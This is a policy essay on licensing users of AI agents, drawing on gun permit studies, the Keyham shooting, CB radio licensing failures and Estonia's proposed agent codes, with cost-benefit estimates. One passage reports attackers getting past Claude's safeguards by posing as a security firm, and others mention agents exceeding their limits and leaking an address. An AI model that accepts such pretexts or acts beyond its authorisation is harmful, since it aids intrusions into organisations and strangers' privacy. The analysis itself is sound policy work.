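US federal law requires only a check at the point of sale when someone buys a gun from a dealer. The buyer fills in a form, the dealer sends it to the FBI, and the FBI usually answers within minutes. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that the sale can go ahead if the FBI hasn't finished after three business days. Private sellers don't have to run a check unless their state requires one.

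Under a permit-to-purchase law, nobody may sell a buyer a handgun until he has obtained a permit from the police or another public authority. Connecticut adopted such a law in 1995. According to Connecticut Public's *New Analysis Attempts to Quantify Impact of Handgun Regulations in State* (2015), a buyer must take a safety course and pass a background check to get the permit, and only then can he buy the gun. The course takes eight hours. Applicants must be at least 21 and give their fingerprints, so a borrowed identity card isn't enough. The state turns down people with felony convictions, some lesser convictions or certain recent psychiatric admissions, and anyone it refuses can appeal to a state board.

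Missouri's 1921 law required less. Buyers applied for a permit in person at the sheriff's office, which arranged the background check, and they needed the permit even to buy from a private seller. Missouri repealed the law in August 2007.

British police make a broader judgment about the applicant. Great Britain banned nearly all handguns after the 1996 Dunblane school shooting, but people can still own rifles and shotguns. Under the Firearms Act 1968, someone who wants a rifle must satisfy the police that he is fit to have it, has a good reason, and won't endanger the public. Shooting deer on land where he has permission and target shooting at an approved club both count as good reasons, but self-defense does not.

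An applicant for a gun certificate names two people who have known him for at least two years and will vouch for his character. The police ask his doctor about conditions such as depression or drug abuse, and an officer usually visits his home to interview him and inspect the cabinet where he will lock up the gun. The certificate lasts five years. If the police refuse to grant one, he can appeal to a court.

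The test for a shotgun certificate is easier to pass. The police must grant one unless they find that the applicant has no good reason to own a shotgun or would be a danger.

### What happened in Connecticut and Missouri

Researchers can't assign gun laws to states at random, so they have studied the two states that changed theirs. For Connecticut, they estimated what would have happened without the law by building a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted average of other states whose gun homicide rates had followed Connecticut's before 1995. According to The Independent (2015), it was mostly Rhode Island, with some Maryland and traces of California, Nevada and New Hampshire. Over the next ten years, the real Connecticut had 40 percent fewer gun homicides than the synthetic one.

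Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticized the comparison, pointing out that Rhode Island made up 72 percent of it and that gun homicides fell in most other states too. VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, suspected that an odd spike in Rhode Island's crime had produced much of the gap. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2015), objected that the researchers had left out Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey, the states most like Connecticut, because they already had permit laws. Excluding them is normal practice, since they can't show what happens without a permit law, but it made the estimate depend heavily on Rhode Island, a small state.

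A later study followed Connecticut for 22 years and estimated the reduction at 28 percent. According to slides by Webster (2022), a gun-policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, none of 32 comparison states had as large a reduction relative to its own synthetic version. The effect therefore looks smaller than first estimated, but it persisted after Rhode Island's spike had passed.

Missouri allows the reverse test because it repealed its permit requirement. If the permits had been preventing gun homicides, these should have risen after the repeal. But the repeal came just before the 2008 recession, which may have affected violent states differently from peaceful ones. To account for this, Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, divided Missouri's neighbors into those with more gun homicides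 than Missouri in the mid-1990s and those with fewer. If the recession's effect grew or shrank steadily with a state's level of violence, its effect on Missouri should lie between its effects on the two groups.

| Gun homicides per 100,000 people a year | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 |
| More violent neighbors (Arkansas, Illinois, Tennessee) | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 |
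| Less violent neighbors (Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Oklahoma) | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |

Subtracting each group's change from Missouri's gives an effect of between

1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 and 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3

extra gun homicides per 100,000 people a year, an increase of 17 to 27 percent over what Missouri would otherwise have had.

Missouri also adopted a "stand your ground" law in 2007, which made it easier to claim self-defense after a shooting, and the 2014 unrest in Ferguson may have weakened its policing. Hasegawa and colleagues found that Missouri still did worse than both comparison groups when they used data only through 2013. They also treated each other state as if it had repealed a permit law on the same day as Missouri. Two states showed a larger "effect" than Missouri when compared with their less violent neighbors, and one did when compared with its more violent neighbors. Each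 comparison included fewer than 40 states, so a rise like Missouri's would be unusual as a coincidence but not extraordinary.

Other results for Missouri fit less well. A synthetic-control study put the increase in gun homicides at 47 percent, about twice as high. Webster's slides also report an 18 percent rise in non-gun homicides, which a handgun law should hardly affect, though his first study of the repeal found almost no change in them. If non-gun homicides did rise, something besides the repeal was probably making Missouri more violent.

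Suicides followed the same pattern as homicides. Connecticut Public (2015) reports that gun suicides fell by 15.4 percent in Connecticut after its law and rose by 16.1 percent in Missouri after the repeal. A different statistical method confirmed the fall but not the rise. NRA-ILA (2020), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, complained about a later study in which New York made up 46 percent of the weighted mix of states compared with Missouri for teenage gun suicides.

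Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, reviewed 17 studies that used the method and called the evidence for permit laws compelling, though they acknowledged that it all came from Connecticut and Missouri. Studies of many states avoid that limitation. One of them, *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, links permit laws to fewer gun homicides but warns that states where killings are already falling may be the ones that pass such laws.

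RAND, a research organization that has graded studies of gun policy since 2016, is more cautious. RAND (2026) reports "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, based on a review that now covers 207 studies of all kinds of gun laws. But according to Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, RAND still rates the evidence as "limited", its lowest grade for a law that seems to have an effect. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls much the same evidence "strong". They differ largely on how much can be concluded from two states. The laws probably save lives, but nobody can say with confidence how many they would save in another state that adopted them.

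It is also unclear which part of a permit law accounts for its effect. The background check may account for some of it. RAND finds moderate evidence that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides, a higher grade than it gives permit laws, according to Napoletano. The synthetic-control studies that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed found no clear effect of such checks on gun deaths, but many sellers ignored the checks and many police forces didn't enforce them. Having to visit a sheriff may deter people who buy guns for criminals. The delay may also help, since RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. A delay would do less to stop someone who wants an AI agent for fraud, because fraud is rarely impulsive.

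### The Keyham shooting

On August 12, 2021, Jake Davison, 22, shot dead his mother and then four other people in Keyham, a district of Plymouth in southwest England. One of the dead was a three-year-old girl. He shot and wounded two more people before he killed himself. He owned his shotgun legally, on a certificate from Devon and Cornwall Police.

He had applied in 2017, and the police knew he had been violent at school. They asked his doctor for medical information, but the doctor declined, as the rules then allowed. The police granted the certificate anyway in January 2018.

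In September 2020 Davison attacked two teenagers in a park. Instead of prosecuting him, the police put him on a program for people who admit minor offenses. The firearms unit took away his shotgun and certificate only in December, after someone working on the program raised concerns. The unit gave both back in July 2021, about five weeks before he used the gun.

The inquest jury concluded in February 2023 that serious police failures had contributed to the deaths. It found that the firearms unit should not have granted or returned the certificate, and had an unsafe habit of deciding in the applicant's favor. Managers had not supervised decisions properly, and staff lacked training. The jury also criticized the lack of national training for firearms licensing staff, which an official inquiry had called for after Dunblane, more than 25 years earlier.

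The government changed its guidance within months of the shooting, and police must now have medical information before they grant a certificate. But better information would not have been enough to prevent the shooting, because in 2021 the unit already knew about the attack in the park, had the gun and had the legal power to keep it.

Davison had no conviction for the attack, so a rule based only on convictions would also have let him keep the gun. Officials could have stopped him only by judging him as a person, and they got that judgment wrong. A government that gave officials the same power over users of AI agents would need to train those officials, give them time for each case and have someone review their decisions, which would be hard with millions of applicants.

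### How much officials should be free to decide

American officials have less freedom than British officials to refuse a gun license, especially since the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. The case concerned licenses to carry a concealed handgun in public, not permits to buy one. New York granted an unrestricted license only to people with "proper cause", which its courts took to mean a greater need for self-defense than other people had. The state had denied unrestricted licenses to two men who wanted to carry guns for ordinary self-defense.

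*More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?* (VerBruggen, 2022) describes the two kinds of licensing system. In a "may-issue" state like New York, officials could refuse an applicant who met every formal requirement. In a "shall-issue" state, anyone who passes the background check, pays the fee and completes any required training gets the license.

The Court struck down New York's requirement by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that people do not have to show a special need to exercise a constitutional right, and that a gun law must fit the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. The Court did not object to shall-issue licenses as such. It accepted background checks and safety courses because they give officials definite standards to apply, but it left open challenges to long waits and very high fees.

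Lower courts have let states keep much of their screening. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's permit-to-purchase law, which requires fingerprints and a course. New York responded to *Bruen* by requiring "good moral character" instead of proper cause. Another appeals court let that requirement stand for the time being but blocked a rule that made applicants list their social media accounts.

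The effect of taking away officials' power to refuse applicants is hard to measure. *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017) compared states that adopted shall-issue laws with synthetic versions of themselves and estimated that violent crime was 13 to 15 percent higher ten years later. Degli Esposti and colleagues mention a reply that reran the analysis and found decreases more often than increases. Still, RAND gives its highest grade to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase violence, according to The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence.

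Even if RAND is right, these studies don't show that officials are good at spotting dangerous people. Many more people carry guns after a state adopts a shall-issue law, and violence could rise for that reason alone. A may-issue system that refused nine in ten applicants at random might have prevented as much violence.

Officials can also abuse the power to refuse. In 1956, after someone bombed his home, Martin Luther King Jr. applied for a license to carry a gun in Alabama, and the authorities turned him down. More recently, officers in the New York police department's licensing division took bribes to approve gun licenses. In *Bruen*, groups of public defenders in New York sided with the gun owners because the people they saw prosecuted for carrying a gun without a license were nearly all Black or Hispanic.

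The argument for discretion is that no list of rules would have caught Davison. The argument against it is that a good applicant can't know what he has to prove, and a biased official can hide his bias. Fixed requirements are easier to check, and some may prevent part of the harm that discretion is meant to prevent. *Deregulation of public civilian gun carrying and violent crimes* found more gun assaults in states that stopped requiring training for a carry license, and recommends that states require live-fire training after *Bruen*.

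For AI agents, a government could fix most of the grounds for refusal in advance, such as a recent conviction for fraud, stalking or computer crime. It could allow officials to refuse on other grounds only if they give written reasons and the applicant can appeal to someone outside the agency. Officials could still act on something like the attack in the park, and there would be a record of refusals that a court or journalist could check for bias.

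### How AI companies screen their users

AI companies already refuse some people access to their models' more dangerous skills. A security researcher and a criminal may both ask a model to find a weakness in a network, and the company often can't tell from the request which of them wrote it. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added levels for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defense, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports.

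OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from mid-2026, describes three levels of access. Everyone gets the ordinary model with its standard safeguards. Approved users get the same model with safeguards that interfere less with defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software. A few users who pass stronger checks get a special model for simulated attacks. OpenAI has since released newer models.

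Applicants may have to describe their organization, their security experience and the work they plan to do. OpenAI then weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Approval is not automatic, and customers can't buy it. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share their access.

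Individuals must also pass a government ID check. Since September 1, 2026, they have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes an account harder to steal, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who don't use one go back to the standard level.

OpenAI's program resembles a British firearm certificate more than an American permit. The applicant has to give a good reason, the approval covers stated uses, and the decision-makers have wide discretion. But OpenAI also considers what applicants can contribute, whereas British police don't ask whether an applicant will be useful to the shooting community. This may favor established companies over students and hobbyists who intend no harm.

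The biggest difference is the right to appeal a refusal. A British applicant can go to court, and a Connecticut applicant can go to a state board. OpenAI's help page tells approved users to contact support if the model wrongly blocks a request, but it describes no appeal for people whose application fails. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says he passed the identity check but still got a message that OpenAI couldn't verify him or that his account was ineligible. The message told him to contact support, which said it had no way to take the matter further. He says Anthropic had accepted him for its similar program immediately. This is one person's account, and he suspected a bug, but an appeal process would also help find bugs.

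A refused applicant loses fairly little for now, since he keeps the ordinary model. By LaFollette's standard, an imperfect test can justify a restriction this light. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese application form for organizations, states that the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse but should greatly reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards. Under OpenAI's terms, an organization that breaks the program's rules must cover what OpenAI has to pay others as a result.

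Companies screen everyone else mainly by banning accounts after they notice misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing its clients' defenses. Anthropic banned their accounts as it identified them, but by then the group had targeted about 30 organizations and broken into a few. An identity check before access would have made it harder to pose as a security firm's employees, though a government can supply convincing papers.

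A user banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can appeal only to the company that banned him, but he can still use another company's model. A driver who loses her license, by contrast, can't legally drive any car. A public license for using AI could give people a fairer hearing and make a refusal apply at every company, but a wrong decision would then shut someone out of every service at once.

### Why screening would work less well for agents

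A gun permit works only if someone checks it. A dealer who sells to someone without a permit risks prison and the loss of his business. He can check the permit when he hands over the gun, but the provider of an AI agent can check the user's license at every login. If the government withdraws the license, the provider can cut off access within minutes, whereas police had to collect Davison's shotgun from him and store it.

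An open model has no such seller. The site that offers it for download could ask for a license, but a licensed user can then give copies to a thousand people who never have to show one. Attackers already use open models, so screening by providers mainly stops people who need the best closed models or don't know how to run their own. That still helps while closed models remain several months ahead. A government could try to control who gets the computing power to run large models, but this raises its own legal problems.

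Screening for bad intent also does nothing to prevent accidents. Nothing known about MJ Rathbun's operator suggests he would have failed a background check, and he may well have had two friends who would vouch for him. The staff at Anthropic and its partner Irregular who left a test connected to the internet were the kind of people trusted-access programs are meant to let in. Matt Robb had only listed a keyboard for sale. In the incidents where an agent did the most harm to strangers, the cause was carelessness, a faulty product or a model that exceeded its limits.

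A screen's refusals are also more likely to be mistakes when dangerous people are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of Muse's 10 million account holders, or one in 10,000, plan to use an agent for a serious crime. A very good screen might catch 80 percent of them and wrongly refuse only 1 percent of everyone else. It would refuse 800 people planning crimes and about 100,000 honest people, or about 125 honest people for every person correctly refused.

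The same screen does much better on a small group in which criminals are more common. If 10,000 people apply for a model that can break into networks, and one in 100 of them is a criminal, the screen refuses 80 criminals and 99 honest people. These rates are invented, and no one has measured how well any such screen works on users of AI. But the number of honest people refused for each criminal depends mostly on how rare criminals are among the applicants, and a better screen can't easily make up for that. Even a screen that wrongly refused only one honest person in 1,000 would turn away about 12 honest Muse users for each criminal.

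The three-stage scheme described earlier could therefore skip background checks for open use and the restricted license. They make more sense for a full license, or for specific abilities such as hacking, where a single criminal can do great damage and there are few enough applicants for someone to read each file. An applicant who passed the check would still have to take the practical exam, since a clean record doesn't show whether he would notice that his test system was online.

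## How unlicensed users are identified and stopped

Refusing someone a license protects nobody if they can do the activity anyway. The United States required Citizens Band (CB) radio users to have licenses until 1983, when the FCC dropped the requirement after huge numbers of people had ignored it for years. Many people also drive without a license, but states still require one, largely because police can see a car, stop it and find out who is driving.

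### How Citizens Band licensing broke down

The FCC created a radio service for the general public in 1945, but suitable equipment was expensive, and the agency had issued only 40,000 licenses by 1958. That year it opened Citizens Band (CB) radio on frequencies that cheaper radios could use. CB was for business messages, necessary personal messages and emergencies. In 1965 the FCC banned idle chat, but it had trouble enforcing the ban, and violations increased.

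Ten years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the problem. *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) reports that almost anyone could get a license and that many people used CB radio without one. The number of licenses rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first six months of 1975. The FCC had just cut the price of a five-year license from $20 to $4. An examiner spent about two minutes on each application, enough to check that the form was complete but not much else. New license holders who wanted to read the rules had to buy a copy for $5.35.

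A license this easy to get is close to registration, but CB licensing also failed as a way to register users. The FCC gave each license holder a call sign, a unique series of letters and numbers, which operators had to announce at the beginning and end of each transmission. Anyone who heard a station breaking the rules could report its call sign to the FCC, which could look up the license holder's name and address. But many operators used nicknames instead, such as Silver Fox, Bootlegger and Mule Skinner. Failing to give a call sign was the most common violation and made up a quarter of the 9,600 that the FCC cited in fiscal year 1974. There were certainly many more violations, because the FCC often heard them but couldn't tell whose station it was.

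To find a CB operator who didn't identify himself, engineers had to drive around with direction-finding equipment. The FCC planned 13 traveling teams for this work but could afford only four. Each team spent several evenings in a city and then moved on. In the operations GAO observed, teams took up to an hour to locate a single violator. GAO concluded that the visits had little lasting effect. The FCC had no good way to measure their effect, since it often took its follow-up readings on a Sunday evening, when people used CB differently.

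The fines were too small and too rare to deter many people. Between fiscal years 1972 and 1974, the FCC imposed 2,272 fines totaling $488,000 but collected only $105,902, partly because it routinely reduced $100 fines to $25. It seldom pursued people who refused to pay, since federal prosecutors didn't want to spend time on such small debts. In fiscal 1974 it collected about $55,000, when roughly a million people held licenses. Even if only one in ten broke the rules that year, the average violator would have paid about 50 cents.

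The law let the FCC fine only license holders. Unlicensed operators usually got a warning letter. The FCC could ask for a criminal prosecution, but it thought this too severe for most cases. Someone who bought a license therefore gave the government his name and address and became liable to fines he would otherwise have escaped.

When the FCC inspected trucks with CB radios, it found that nearly 57 percent of the operators were unlicensed. The share among all CB users may have been lower, because truckers used CB to warn one another about police radar and weighing stations and so had more reason than most to stay anonymous. The FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates ranged from 50 to 80 percent. GAO found no reliable figure for the total.

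Much of the harm fell on people who used CB as the FCC intended. In a GAO survey of business users whose licenses were about to expire, 62 percent of respondents said they got through on the first attempt half the time or less, and 31 percent did not plan to renew. Most of those who were leaving or undecided still needed a radio service. Operators also interfered with their neighbors' television reception by using illegal amplifiers, which cost less than $85 and raised a radio's power about tenfold.

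The FCC responded partly by changing the rules to fit what people were already doing. In August 1975 it took idle chat off the list of prohibited uses and decided that its staff would generally stop monitoring such conversations. It cut the compulsory silence after a five-minute conversation from five minutes to one, which is still the rule today. It also stopped routinely reducing fines and asked Congress for the power to fine unlicensed operators. It now has that power, and used it against John Hays, who had a 750-watt amplifier. But in 1983 it stopped issuing individual CB licenses and relied instead on certified radios and general rules.

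GAO's audit came eight years before that decision, so it can't fully explain the decision, but it does explain why most people could safely ignore the license. A government that licenses users of AI agents could avoid some of the same mistakes at little cost. For example, it could give every new license holder the rules for free and punish unlicensed users at least as heavily as licensed ones, though finding the unlicensed users would be much harder.

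### License plates and call signs

A license plate and a call sign both connect an act to a person, but only the call sign depends on that person's cooperation. Anyone can read a car's plate, whether or not the driver wants them to, and if he removes it, police can stop him because it is missing. A CB operator who left out his call sign didn't stand out from the other people talking on a crowded channel.

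A license plate identifies only the car's owner, but an officer who stops the car can ask for the driver's license and check it against the state's records. Cars are easy to stop because they have to use public roads, and the driver is always inside. To stop unlicensed radio operators, the FCC's engineers had to find the building they were transmitting from and then persuade someone to open the door. A CB operator in Columbus, Ohio, hit one of the engineers and threatened to use a gun.

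Police miss many unlicensed drivers. In the early 2020s, roughly one in six drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal US crashes had no valid license, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Among motorcyclists it was about one in three. These figures include people whose licenses had expired or been suspended, as well as people who never had one. They don't show how much more dangerous unlicensed drivers are, because nobody knows how much of all driving they do. Licensing can evidently be worthwhile even when many people evade it, because most drivers do get a license and police can take unlicensed drivers off the road when they catch them.

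In 1975 the FCC considered making call signs work more like license plates by requiring an automatic transmitter identification system in every new CB radio. The system would send an identifying code without any action by the operator. The FCC noted that it would have to register each radio to its owner, and again after every sale. It did not plan to require the device in radios already in use, so it expected most radios to have one only after six to eight years. It also expected some operators to disable theirs.

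A similar identifier for AI agents would solve only one of these problems. A provider can add it to every copy of its agent in a single update, so nobody would have to wait years for old equipment to wear out. But people share accounts just as they resell radios, and anyone running open-source agent software can delete the lines that send the identifier.

A missing license plate is conspicuous because every car must have one. But an agent that sends no identifying code looks like a person using a website, and most websites don't require people to identify themselves. A missing code would reveal an unlicensed agent only where people also had to prove who they were.

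### Estonia's agent code

Estonia comes closer to that condition than most countries, because its residents already log in to public services and banks with a state-backed digital identity. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to give AI agents official codes. *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Estonian Government, 2026) describes the aim as letting AI act for people, companies and organizations within clear limits that others can check.

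*Built for Delegation* (2026), by Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, describes the plan as an extension of how Estonians already act for one another online. Ilves disagrees with some newspapers' interpretation that Estonia would give agents legal rights. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and government registers all use to identify them. The code is not secret and appears on invoices. To act as someone online, you also need their ID card or phone and their PIN.

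An Estonian accountant can use these codes to file a company's taxes under her own name. The tax authority's system records who gave her the right, what it covers and when it ends. If the company's owner uses an AI agent for the same job, the system identifies only the owner. In the design Ilves describes, the owner would get a second code for his software, recognizably different from his personal one, and could give it limited rights, as he does with the accountant.

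By October the government had narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that companies would have to wait and each person could at first register only one agent. A shared state register would link the agent's code to that person, so authorities could check whom it was acting for. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name and would not give agents their own identities.

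The limit of one agent fits poorly with how people use agents. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka's view that a person might run dozens of agents in a day and needs a single identity that all of them can use. If the law ties the code to one agent, the user's other agents will have no code. If all the user's agents share the code, the register will still show who is responsible, but not which agent acted.

The government gave officials and others 12 days to respond to the draft bill (Деловые ведомости, *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности*, 2026). Practitioners, lawyers and state agencies criticized it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, although the State Chancellery had. The cabinet still approved it on November 12. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act. Parliament does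 not appear to have voted on it by early December.

The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, a technology company that helped design Estonia's online government. It sent 11 pages of comments, called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a reliable way to prove that it is the registered agent and a way to sign documents. Both would have to be about as secure as the ID card and phone-based systems that Estonians use. Ansper warned that the code could make the whole system less secure if an agent had weaker security and its user gave it broad authority.

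Suppose an Estonian lets her agent pay bills from her bank account. Without the agent, a thief who wants her money must steal her phone and learn her PIN. If the agent can make the same payments with a password stored on her laptop, the thief needs only that password. The thief's payments would also carry her agent's code, so the record would point to her. If the code worked without any proof, it would be like the number on her invoices, and anyone who had seen it could use it.

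Cybernetica has a commercial interest in this argument, since it developed the technology behind one of the phone-based systems. But the argument does not depend on whose technology Estonia chooses. The bill the cabinet approved may also differ from the draft Cybernetica read. According to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026), the bill is meant to show whether a person or an agent is acting, and to make an agent's actions secure, checkable and traceable to a particular person. Ansper asks whether a register alone can achieve the second aim.

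The agent code is a form of registration, but it could still help strangers. If Facebook Marketplace had shown such a code when Muse arranged the sale of Matt Robb's keyboard, the buyer, Usman, would have known that he was talking to Robb's agent. But he wouldn't have known whether Robb had allowed the agent to give out his address. Teige says the harder question is who authorized an action.

The code would do less against someone who wants to stay hidden. Daily Baltic describes a draft that lets people register an agent, and nothing in its description suggests a penalty for those who don't. MJ Rathbun's operator, who took care to keep his name away from his agent, would not have registered. To stop such people, a government would need someone to refuse agents that have no code.

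### Where someone could stop an unlicensed user

A user's license is easiest to check at the provider, when she logs in. A provider with millions of customers is also easy for a regulator to inspect. The FCC had to pursue CB users one at a time because, once they had bought a radio, they could transmit without going through a provider.

A provider knows who owns an account, but not always who is using it. A licensed user can lend her password to her brother, or charge other people to pass their requests through her account. The provider might notice an account that is busy at all hours and from several countries. But many legitimate companies' accounts look much the same, because these companies build their own products on a provider's model and pass on their customers' requests. A license law would have to require these companies to check their customers too, or unlicensed users could get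 access through any company that didn't.

Websites could refuse agents whose users have no license, as some banks already refuse all outside agents. A site would first have to recognize the agent, which is easy if the agent announces itself. But an agent that works through an ordinary browser may look like its user. Requiring every visitor to log in with an official identity would solve this problem, but it would also stop people from reading or writing anonymously.

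A less intrusive method lets the agent prove that its user has a license without revealing her name. Ilves explains that digital identity systems outside Estonia mostly use credentials like this, which prove one fact about a person and ideally disclose nothing else. A website would learn only that someone licensed was responsible for the agent. If the agent did harm, a court could order whoever issued the credential to identify the user. The method still wouldn't expose an agent that posed as a human visitor.

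When an agent spends money, the payment company knows whose card it is using and could decline the purchase if the cardholder has no license. This check would miss agents that only publish or send messages. Payment companies could be more useful against unlicensed providers. A 2006 US law requires them to have procedures for blocking payments to illegal gambling sites, and a government could similarly make them refuse payments to AI services that don't check licenses. Customers could get around the block by paying in cryptocurrency, as some gamblers do.

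When a user runs an open model on her home computer, there may be nobody to check whether she has a license. Her internet company sees mostly encrypted traffic, much like that of any heavy internet user. FCC engineers could trace a CB signal to the house it came from, but an investigator looking for an unlicensed agent would usually have nothing to trace until the agent had harmed someone, and then might find only an anonymous email address.

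Heavy penalties can't easily make up for such a small chance of getting caught. Suppose the license takes $50 worth of a user's time and money, and the government catches one in 1,000 unlicensed users each year. The fine that would make it worth her while to get the license for a single year is

$50 ÷ 0.001 = $50,000.

Many people couldn't pay a fine that large, and a court might think it absurd if the person's agent had done no harm. If the license lasted five years, someone without one would risk being caught throughout that time, and a fine of about $10,000 would be enough to deter them. That is still far more than the FCC ever fined a CB user for leaving out a call sign. Many people would get the license anyway because they prefer to obey the law, but they are probably not the people lawmakers worry about most.

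Foreign services are the remaining gap. A large foreign company that advertises and takes payments in a country will usually follow that country's rules, because it could otherwise lose business there. A small company may ignore the rules. The government could then order app stores to remove its app and internet companies to block its site, but users could still reach the site through a virtual private network, which hides the country they are in.

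Each of these companies also sees only part of what a user does. To identify someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, investigators might have to combine records from several model companies, a website and an email service, and the law doesn't always allow that. In 1973 the Pennsylvania state police asked the FCC to identify truckers who were using CB to avoid speed traps. The FCC could not help, because federal law barred it from disclosing what it heard in conversations it monitored. To make a license for agents enforceable, lawmakers would have to decide in advance which records companies must keep and who may see them.

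### Who would escape

The people who most need stopping already use routes that a license check would miss. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models, which makes an attacker look like somebody else to the provider.

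Licensing might increase the trade in resold access. People now buy this access because it is cheaper or because a company has banned them. If every user needed a license, people who had failed the exam or didn't want to take it would buy resold access too. A provider can close any reseller's account it finds, but the reseller can open another with a stolen or borrowed license.

The UK agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. For this kind of harm, a government would probably achieve more by helping potential victims protect their systems than by licensing everyone who uses an agent.

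The finding concerns criminals, but licensing is also meant for careless people, who have less reason to hide. Someone who signs up for Muse to sell a keyboard is unlikely to buy stolen access or install an open model to avoid a short exam. If her provider asked for a license, she would probably get one or do without the agent. Checks by providers could therefore reach most careless users of consumer services, but not careless hobbyists who prefer to build their own agents, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

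How much this matters depends on how dangerous the people outside the system are. Suppose 95 percent of agent users go through a provider that checks licenses, and the other 5 percent run their own agents or use resold access. If each person in the smaller group is 20 times as likely to cause serious harm, that group accounts for

(5 × 20) ÷ (5 × 20 + 95 × 1) = 100 ÷ 195,

or about 51 percent of the harm. The license would then cover nearly all users and miss slightly more than half of the danger. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a government that reported a compliance rate of 95 percent would be telling the public little about how much safer it was.

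The government would have a better chance of catching unlicensed users if it required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to ask for a license before a customer runs hundreds of agents on their machines. This would not catch someone running an open model on one computer, but that person could run far fewer agents at once.

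## What a license costs, whom it shuts out and what the law allows

Even a license that everyone obeys can cost more than the harm it prevents. The estimate below applies the 2024 proposal for an AI Driver's Licence to personal agents. The first three figures come from real cases or from the proposal, and the last three are assumptions:

- 10 million people apply, about as many as signed up for Muse in its first weeks.
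- An official spends two minutes on each application, as the FCC did for Citizens Band radio.
- The course takes five to twelve hours.
- An official works 1,800 hours a year.
- An hour of an applicant's time is worth $20.
- The license cuts the harm that a holder does to other people by 20 percent.

Reviewing the applications takes about 333,000 hours, a year's work for 185 officials. If each hour costs the government $50, the total is about $17 million, or less than $2 per applicant. The course takes time worth $100 to $240 per applicant, or $1 billion to $2.4 billion in total. Applicants therefore bear nearly the whole cost, and their share does not appear in any government budget.

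If officials instead spent half an hour on each file, as they might to judge someone's character, the same applications would keep about 2,800 of them busy for a year.

If the license costs a holder *c* and cuts the harm she does by a fraction *r*, it breaks even when that harm would otherwise have been

*H* = *c* ÷ *r*.

With a 20 percent cut, *H* is between $100 ÷ 0.2 = $500 and $240 ÷ 0.2 = $1,200 over the life of the license. These figures leave out the system's fixed costs, such as writing the exam and running the register.

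Most people who use an agent to shop or write letters probably cause much less harm than that. If one user in 10,000 caused $200,000 of harm while licensed and the others caused none, the average would be $20 per user. But the user in the earlier liability example, whose agent had a 1 percent chance each year of doing $200,000 of damage, would cause an expected $10,000 of harm over five years. Cutting that harm by 20 percent would save other people $2,000, more than eight times the cost of the longest course.

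### Changing the assumptions

People who keep using agents without a license have little effect on the break-even point. If half of all users ignore the law, they spend no time on the course and become no more careful, so the total cost and the total benefit both fall by half.

This changes if the people who skip the license are more dangerous. Suppose, as before, that 5 percent of users are outside the system and each is 20 times as dangerous as a licensed user. Licensed users then do only about half as much harm as the average user, so average harm per user has to be nearly twice as high before the license is worth its cost. Evasion also raises the cost per license, because fixed costs are spread over fewer people. A $100 million register costs $10 per holder if 10 million people get licenses, and $20 if only 5 million do.

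| Assumption changed | Harm per user at which the license breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | $500 to $1,200 |
| An applicant's hour is worth $40 | $1,000 to $2,400 |
| Administration costs $50 per license | $750 to $1,450 |
| The 5 percent who skip the license are 20 times as risky | $975 to $2,340 (average of all users) |
| The license cuts harm by 50 percent | $200 to $480 |
| The license cuts harm by 2 percent | $5,000 to $12,000 |

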